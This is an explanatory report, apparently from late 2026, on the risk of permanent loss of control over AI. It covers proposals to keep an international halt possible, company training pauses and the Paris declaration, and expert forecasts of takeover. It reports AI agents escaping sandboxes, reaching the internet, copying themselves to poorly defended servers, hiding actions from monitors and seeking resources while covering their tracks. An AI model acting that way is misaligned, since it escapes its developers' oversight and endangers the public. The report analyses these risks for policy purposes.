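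Inherited aims are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a model can behave well until it meets a situation its tests did not cover. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. According to Pachocki, one cause is that this reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to correct those messages during training.

There may also be an earlier point of no return. In Gardels' *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell places it at the moment when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to learn how to keep it. He says most people he talks to think that moment has already passed. Nobody can check this, because both lengths of time are unknown, and people could still extend the first by slowing AI development or shorten the second by putting more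 work into control.

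## Will it still be possible to halt AI development later?

Slowing AI development would give people more time to learn how to control AI, but governments would need to be able to slow it when they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether they will still be able to. They could lose that ability even if no model escapes, because AI chips have spread too widely and training has become too cheap.

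### The halt that Barnett has in mind

Barnett considers the option preserved if major governments that came to see further frontier development as unacceptably risky could still restrict it enough. The restrictions he has in mind come from a draft international agreement that he helped write in 2025:

- States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where equipment checks that nobody is using them for banned training.
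- They follow new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on more efficient training.
- They inspect one another.

People could keep using existing models, which Barnett assumes are not "catastrophically dangerous". He applies that term to any model that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

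A government that only wanted to slow development, or to require particular safety techniques, would need most of the same machinery and would also need to know that its rivals were complying. A government content to rely on liability law or companies' own safety reports could do without much of that machinery.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

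| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips, or cannot track new ones | |
| Training limits | | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need far less training |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
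| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; alliances shift or AI development spreads to more countries | |

Most of the political failures are reversible because governments can change their policies, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a file or make researchers forget a better algorithm.

Barnett also marks which pathways could cause others. Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to somebody developing a catastrophically dangerous model. One of the eight is states refusing inspection, which he rates as reversible. A government might therefore refuse inspectors for two years and then change its mind, but by then somebody might already have built the model that the inspections were meant to prevent.

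The hardware is still fairly easy to control. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make virtually all high-end chips. But a small share of the world's chips could still be enough for a secret training run. Barnett cites a CNN report from March 2026 that the co-founder of a technology company had been charged with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At a guessed price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

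### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

A training run on 100,000 chips needs a large site and a lot of electricity. Satellite images, power supplies and purchase records can help inspectors find it. The finished model is much harder to find because each copy needs only about 16 chips. The same 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, each in a different place.

Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would look for a few very large clusters. To stop people using a dangerous model that already existed, they would have to monitor even small clusters. They would also have to recognise forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or check that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett concludes that never training the model would be far cheaper.

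Halting AI development could become harder because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small clusters that exchange data over the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Models can also become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, so a model trained within the limit might still become dangerous in use. Running a model for a very long time might require a large cluster, though, which inspectors would already be watching.

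A model that could automate AI research would most undermine a plan to halt AI development. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI today, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. A model that did their work would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective, and it could find more efficient ways to train models without needing a large training run to do so.

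### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If a state trained a dangerous model and later deleted it, its rivals would want proof. The state could show them empty disks, but it could not show that nobody had first copied the weights, which would fit on a portable drive.

Ordinary training makes deletion harder to verify because developers run many copies of the weights on different chips and save many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at different stages. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker might still recover the weights by measuring physical traces of a chip's activity, such as its power use. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider, and may also have the strongest reason to keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. In July, OpenAI needed six extra days to find one remaining version of a model on its own machines, even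 though nobody was trying to hide it.

A hidden copy of a model is harmless while nobody runs it. Monitoring could therefore contain the model even if inspectors could not prove that every copy was gone. It would have to cover every cluster large enough to run the model, and continue until inspectors could rule out a surviving copy.

### How fast a limit on computing power goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

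t = ln F ÷ ln r

| Fall in the computing power needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100,000-fold | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

If the computing power needed to train a given model fell 1,000-fold, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need 100 for the same length of time. If it fell 100,000-fold, the run would need only one chip, although a single chip might not have enough memory. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Faster chips would make that possible sooner.

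The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. But training a model to predict text is only the first stage of making a modern one. Much of the later progress came from further training that teaches a model to reason and use tools, which a measure of text prediction mostly misses.

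The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) by Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match a capability level someone else has already reached. Unlike the first developer to reach it, they know the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers. Some also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

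The lower figure is probably the better guide while nobody has trained a dangerous model, because there is no such model to learn from. Once one exists and others can use it, the catch-up rate matters more. Both figures come from years when research was well funded and had few restrictions, so a halt that restricted research should slow progress. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need such restrictions. Without them, governments would have to divide the training limit after six months by about 1.7 at the slower rate, or by nearly 8 at the faster one.

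### How far to trust the ratings

MIRI advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so Barnett is not a neutral judge of whether governments should prepare for one. Much of his case rests on facts that anyone can check, such as how few factories make advanced chips. Barnett presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, but he gives no method that other researchers could use to reproduce the ratings.

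Barnett's ratings also seem to mix up whether people can undo a development with whether they can counteract it. Nobody can withdraw published knowledge about distributed training or better algorithms, but Barnett rates distributed training "difficult" and algorithmic progress "almost impossible", perhaps because governments have more ways to counteract distributed training.

It is harder to decide where danger begins. Under Barnett's definition, a model that can substantially help to build a catastrophic one is already too dangerous to train. Anthropic says that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August. If that counts as substantial help, limiting training would no longer be enough, and inference monitoring should already have begun. If it doesn't, someone has to specify what would count. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so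 he recommends acting early.

That advice is sound if the early measures have few downsides and the loss would be permanent. But given the same uncertainty, a halt could remain possible for decades. Even if governments lost the ability to impose a nearly complete halt, they might still be able to slow the leading companies. A hidden group with a few thousand chips would be a serious problem for Barnett's plan, but the group would probably take longer to build a dangerous model than a company with a hundred times as many chips.

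### Would controls concentrate power or weaken defence?

Moving chips into a few monitored data centres would give power to whoever ran or inspected those centres. Barnett also suggests that governments limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power remotely. These buyers would keep their access to computing power but depend more on the largest cloud companies and the governments that regulate them. Barnett discusses how rival states could check one another, but says little about how citizens or small companies could challenge a decision to cut them off.

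In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, raised a related concern about safety rules in general. He argued that federal rules should not entrench the leading companies or become a way of regulating open-weight models. He also gave the usual reply to the charge that regulation concentrates power, which is that frontier companies now largely write their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would take power away from them. This is a good reply for rules on testing and disclosure, but it does much less to answer worries about centralizing the chips, which Lehane did not propose.

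Pachocki considers the strongest argument for continuing AI development to be that a halt would deny defenders the better models they need against attackers. Under Barnett's plan, defenders could keep using existing models, and attackers would be limited to models of roughly the same capability. The argument becomes much stronger if a state secretly trains a better model during the halt, because defenders who obeyed the rules would have only weaker ones.

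Critics may also doubt that rival powers would accept such inspections. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which inspectors can count as they counted missiles, though states may refuse to open military data centres. It doesn't work for model weights, which, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a portable drive.

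### The companies' pauses

Companies can stop their own work much faster than governments can agree on a treaty, and several times in 2026 companies paused or delayed some of their training. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

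OpenAI's broader pause followed the training run of 20 September in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training and internal use of the company's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed the work on 1 October and described the repairs on 23 October.

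OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company patched the flaws and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

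METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

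These pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced work at short notice and make good use of the time. They are weak evidence about a halt lasting years, because OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough, and it kept its staff, chips and weights ready to start again.

Competition makes longer pauses less likely. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). In September, OpenAI's Lehane promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. He also asked for shared standards, including international ones, for when to do so. Shared standards would matter more than the promise, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

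### The shutdown promise made in Paris

On 9 November, governments and AI companies agreed a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) gives six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The extra governments may have signed later, since the declaration is open to new signatures.

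The developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, both during training and while their own staff are using them. That wording covers the July break-in, which began in an internal test, but not the cases in which a loss of control is most likely to be permanent, namely an escaped copy on somebody else's machines or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

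The clause also doesn't specify what should trigger a shutdown, how fast it should be or who should test it. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between OpenAI's alarm and the first attempt to stop the test runs. OpenAI said it had improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training in October, so it may already have done part of what it promised in Paris. An outside evaluator could check this by ordering an unannounced shutdown and timing it.

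Other parts of the declaration could also help a government considering a halt. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share timely information about serious incidents. They also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise and to accept oversight by those authorities, though the strength of these last two promises depends on what each country requires.

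The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The French safety group CeSIA also complained that it could not be enforced, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

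The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Without the two countries that lead AI development, the signatories could not impose a worldwide halt.

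### Accords, talks and laws

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could help the government learn what a company was building, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

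Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments have not agreed to limit AI development. Barnett nevertheless considers diplomacy between them a priority, because any lasting halt would need both governments. He suggests they begin by exchanging information about their large data centres and their models' abilities. An incident channel is much more limited, but it gives officials a way to talk before they have to negotiate about inspections.

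The European Union has gone further in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act (2024). It can demand information, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would not by themselves stop a company from training a model in the United States, but a company that wants European customers has a strong reason to comply.

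The Act also shows how a threshold can become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission. Between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and August 2026, the computing power needed to match a model at that threshold would have fallen to a ninth at the 3-fold annual rate, or to 1/3,600 at the 60-fold rate. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate models that fall below it, so the rule can remain useful if the Commission keeps updating it.

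### What would still help in several years?

Anthropic's change of policy showed that a promise is useful only while the people who made it want to keep it. Legal powers, records of where chips are and monitoring equipment that already works would help a later government more than promises would. Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation, and the measures taken so far cover some of these better than others.

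| Preparation | What exists |
|---|---|
| Track existing chips | US export controls cover some sales, but smugglers evade them |
| Keep chip-making concentrated | Export controls on manufacturing equipment |
| Build monitoring for chips | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Track what models can do | EU powers to demand information; voluntary audits and incident reports |
| Talk to rival states | The US–China dialogue |

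The EU's powers do the most to preserve the option of a halt because they are already law, but they mainly provide information. Export controls are also binding, but the United States adopted them to limit China's access to advanced chips and can relax them for other reasons. In May it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report that Barnett cites. Legal sales leave records that smuggling does not, but inspectors would still need China's permission to see the chips. Strict controls, however, give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would make worldwide production harder to track.

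The Paris declaration, the White House accord and the companies' pauses do nothing to locate or monitor chips, and preparations to do so cannot easily wait. Barnett wants new chips to report their location securely and to stop working if they cannot. A government could require this of chips not yet sold, but adding it to those already in use would be much harder. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and the rule began today, the older chips would be only an eighth of the stock after three years. But there would still be about as many of them, apart from any that had worn out, and someone with enough of them could train a model in secret.

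## How soon do experts expect the danger?

Governments that want to be able to halt AI development would have to prepare before the danger arrives, so the timing matters. Forecasts made between September and November 2026 range from six months to ten years. They differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. Some predict a damaging outbreak that people could recover from, some an irreversible loss of control, some human extinction, and some only the arrival of AI capable of causing one of these.

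| Forecaster and date | Event | Chance given | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 12 September | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet | None | March to September 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three | September 2027 and September 2029 |
| Evan Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | September 2036 |
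| Christiano, October | AI that people could hardly defeat if it fought them | "A real chance" | April 2027 to April 2028 |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | "High risk" | November 2029 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 11 November | AI smarter than people | It "might happen" | November 2036 |

Only Christiano's September forecast is explicitly about permanence. Extinction is permanent, and a takeover as Christiano defines it would probably be permanent too. The forecasts by Amodei and Hinton, and Christiano's October forecast, are about what AI will be able to do.

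### A swarm that could take over the internet

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Guide quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Amodei reasoned that July's agents did little harm because their abilities were limited. He argued that those abilities are improving ever faster, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic.

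Some press coverage made Amodei's prediction sound more imminent. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, wrote that it could happen within half a year, but that is only the early end of Amodei's range. Amodei gave no probability, and he predicted only that a swarm would have this ability, which it might never use, so he would not be proved wrong if September 2027 passed without an attack on the internet.

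Amodei did not predict a permanent loss either. Damage of a few hundred billion dollars would count as a bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. He also thinks people still have time to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he believes slowing down for an extra year or two and using the time to improve alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

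Security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the forecast. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed to cost. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines almost for free, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its owner can cut them off, and if they use an open one, somebody has to pay for the chips.

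Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that even without a complete takeover, swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

Lee's argument is good evidence against a lasting botnet but weaker evidence against a brief one. July's agents ran at OpenAI's expense. A stronger swarm in the same position could do great damage before anyone noticed, but OpenAI could still switch it off. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has written that "fears of AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone", as Ravetz and colleagues report. He could be right even if one such swarm proved very damaging.

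### Christiano's argument for an irreversible loss

Christiano set out his reasons in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026). They form a chain:

1. Companies may soon automate AI research fully. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Automated researchers would then improve their own successors. Within six months, algorithms might advance more than they have since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago.
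3. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. This can lead agents to seek resources, undermine human control and cover their tracks.
4. If developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment, people will permanently lose control of it.

Christiano calls the evidence for the second step very uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. Only the fourth step concerns permanence. In the statement, Christiano says he expects that step but does not argue for it in detail.

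His estimates of 4% in one year and 15% in three already allow for the chance that people respond well. He describes them as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They imply that he expects the yearly risk to rise, because a steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years. Reaching 15% requires an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

Christiano sounded more alarmed in Toronto in November. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as one person facing the US military. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast.

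Paul Christiano's own estimate may not have gone up. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. September's 4% arguably fits that description, since it is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over two months he raised one of his assumptions, the chance of a sustained acceleration, from 50% to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. If the overall risk rose in proportion, 4% would become a little over 5%.

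He had been impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, which he said was greater in October than in the previous decade, and by its results on a test of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. In a year, the share of these jobs that AI completed acceptably had risen from less than 2% to about 40%. This second result also matters for whether a model could survive after escaping, because earlier agents' low success rates at freelance work were one reason to doubt that a runaway model could pay for its own chips.

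In October, Christiano called the harm from the year's incidents very small but said that scaling them up to very powerful systems might lead to irreversible harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In his second lecture, he said there was no evidence that AI progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

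### Extinction within ten years

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His reason was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He gave the estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company with a public warning.

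Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports his own estimate of 10% to 20% for AI escaping human control and wiping out humanity, but gives no date. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, which also gives no dates for the risks, Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover a disaster that people caused on purpose with AI they fully controlled.

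Hinton's shorter timeline depends on Christiano's, so the two are not separate estimates of 18 months. Hinton had been saying AI might become smarter than people within 10 years, and then heard Christiano say it could happen in 18 months. "That's terrifying," Hinton said, and he planned to tell European leaders about it. Hinton's remark to the BBC was likewise a comment on Hubinger's number.

### What larger groups have said

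Surveys don't rely on a few famous people, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% when the question covered any advance in AI, and 10% when it covered only people's inability to control AI.

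A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many had no firm number in mind. A larger survey of about 2,800 researchers in 2023 produced the same two medians. These questions are directly about permanence but set no deadline. Another version covered the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

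In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well on short-term questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hubinger's estimate is more than three times the AI specialists' median and covers a much shorter period.

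The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the range of expert views without trying to average them. It reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some consider it improbable but serious enough to prepare for.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that a sudden jump in AI's capability would leave people powerless against it. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. A model may do well on a test long before a hospital or a bank can use it safely, because the organisation has to learn where the model fails, change how people work and satisfy regulators.

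Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay also protects people. Organisations will want a system to do well in minor roles before they trust it with important ones, so a badly flawed system should fail while the stakes are low. The two also think intelligence does not automatically bring power, because power depends on money, access and authority that people can withhold. They therefore put less weight on giving AI the right goals and more on ordinary safeguards such as limited permissions, audits and monitoring, and on institutions that can recover from failures.

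The Hugging Face attack partly supports them, because ordinary measures ended it. But the agents also gained power that nobody had decided to trust them with. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence. He argues that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not give them human-level intelligence. He also expects engineers to give later systems goals and limits they cannot ignore. If he is right, the second step in Christiano's chain does not hold. That would not rule out every danger, because language models have already broken into companies and copied themselves to poorly defended servers without matching people at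 everything.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), objects more to the terms of the debate than to the numbers. He argues that the AI industry has persuaded the public that its engineers are uniquely able to understand the systems they build, so journalists repeat the engineers' predictions without asking what they are based on. This is a fair criticism of how easily figures like Hubinger's have spread, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how governments would respond to it.

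It is less convincing as an explanation of where the fear comes from. Philip Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Turing and Wiener raised the problem decades before the AI industry existed.

### How good have their forecasts been?

No permanent loss of control over AI has happened, so the people who forecast one have no track record on that question. Their past forecasts have sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how fast AI would improve.

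Paul Christiano underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI powerful enough to build a structure around a star to capture its energy. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. The two descriptions of AI are not identical, but thezvi quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress.

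The Forecasting Research Institute's participants made the same mistake. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about the same groups' low estimates of the chance of extinction, although being wrong about a mathematics contest doesn't mean they are wrong about extinction.

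Hinton and Amodei have both predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within six months. In June 2026, nine months after that deadline, Anthropic put the share of its own code written by AI at about 80%. Amodei sets a higher standard for "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where it has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

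Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia, exaggerated when he told an interviewer in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton has also underestimated progress and changed his mind. Until 2023, he thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away.

These few cases suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and to expect it to change everyday work sooner than it did. That fits the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between ability and use. It is less clear whether predicting a loss of control is more like predicting test results or predicting changes in everyday work. An agent can hack its way out of a test without waiting for anyone to adopt it, but to stay at large it would have to deal with the same messy conditions that have slowed AI at work.

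*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 and a takeover by 2030, as 80,000 Hours explains. Those dates have not yet passed. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its estimates both later and earlier. Writers can use a scenario with specific dates to show how events might fit together without thinking those exact dates are likely.

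### Who gains from a frightening forecast?

Warnings about AI can help AI companies promote themselves. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this practice "doom trolling". Freedom Bunker adds that rules to slow AI would also hold back the largest companies' open-weight competitors.

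These motives do not explain everything. Hubinger said his own employer lacked a plan, and Christiano wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the industry were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said senior staff were more worried than junior ones. So many insiders are probably not pretending, though they could all be mistaken.

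Christiano says he holds no equity in OpenAI. He runs a research nonprofit, and Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money more easily when people feel urgency. Gizmodo also thought it cynical to see only that incentive. Some readers of his statement suspected instead that joining the board had led him to soften his language.

Sceptics have financial interests too. Huang made his fortune selling chips, whose sales a slowdown would affect, and LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Security firms profit from fear of hackers, but some of their experts dismissed Amodei's warning.

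Selection bias is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. People who fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, and their work then shows them models misbehaving. Surveys can have a similar bias. Suppose 30% of researchers think the risk is at least 10%, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about AI's future. They would then make up 46% of the replies. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, so a difference like that could change the results considerably. Worried researchers could also be less likely to reply, if they were tired of being asked.

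### Do they disagree about speed or about recovery?

A single estimate of the risk of losing control combines several judgements. Christiano says that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a risk of losing control significantly above 10%. If most of that risk comes from superintelligence, his figures imply at least a 30% chance that its arrival would lead to a loss of control. Two sceptics could give the same low estimate for different reasons, one because they doubt superintelligence will arrive soon and the other because they doubt it would lead to a loss of control.

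**Illustration: the sceptics' figures are invented**

| View | Superintelligence within a year | Permanent loss if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Christiano's, at full speed | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| Doubts the speed | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Doubts the permanence | 33% | 1% | 0.3% |

LeCun is close to the second row, as is anyone who expects hardware or a lack of suitable data to slow progress. If they were wrong about the pace, they would have as much reason to worry as Christiano. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, but they fit the third row better. A very capable model would not alarm them if people could still limit what it did and repair the damage.

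*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, suggests that people disagree less about the distant future of AI than about the near future. The study brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical of the danger, for eight weeks of discussion. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by that year at about 90%. Their estimates were much closer for bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

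The sceptics in that study therefore accepted that powerful AI was coming this century, but they expected society to change more slowly and people to have more chances to respond. People who discuss the incidents of 2026 also disagree about how hard recovery would be. Christiano thinks that if a far more capable model repeated the Hugging Face attack, recovery could be very hard, and thezvi suspects that many people don't believe this. Recovery might be possible if, for example, an AI that had seized control of its own test took its reward and stopped there, or if people noticed while they could still act.

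A few years without a permanent loss of control would be only weak evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose someone finds Christiano's 4% a year and a sceptic's 0.1% equally believable. After one year without a permanent loss, they should give the sceptic's figure only about a 51% chance of being the better one. After three such years, the chance would be 54%, using Christiano's 15% for the whole period. Forecasts about earlier steps can be checked much sooner, including OpenAI's 18-month forecast for automated research and METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become more robust.

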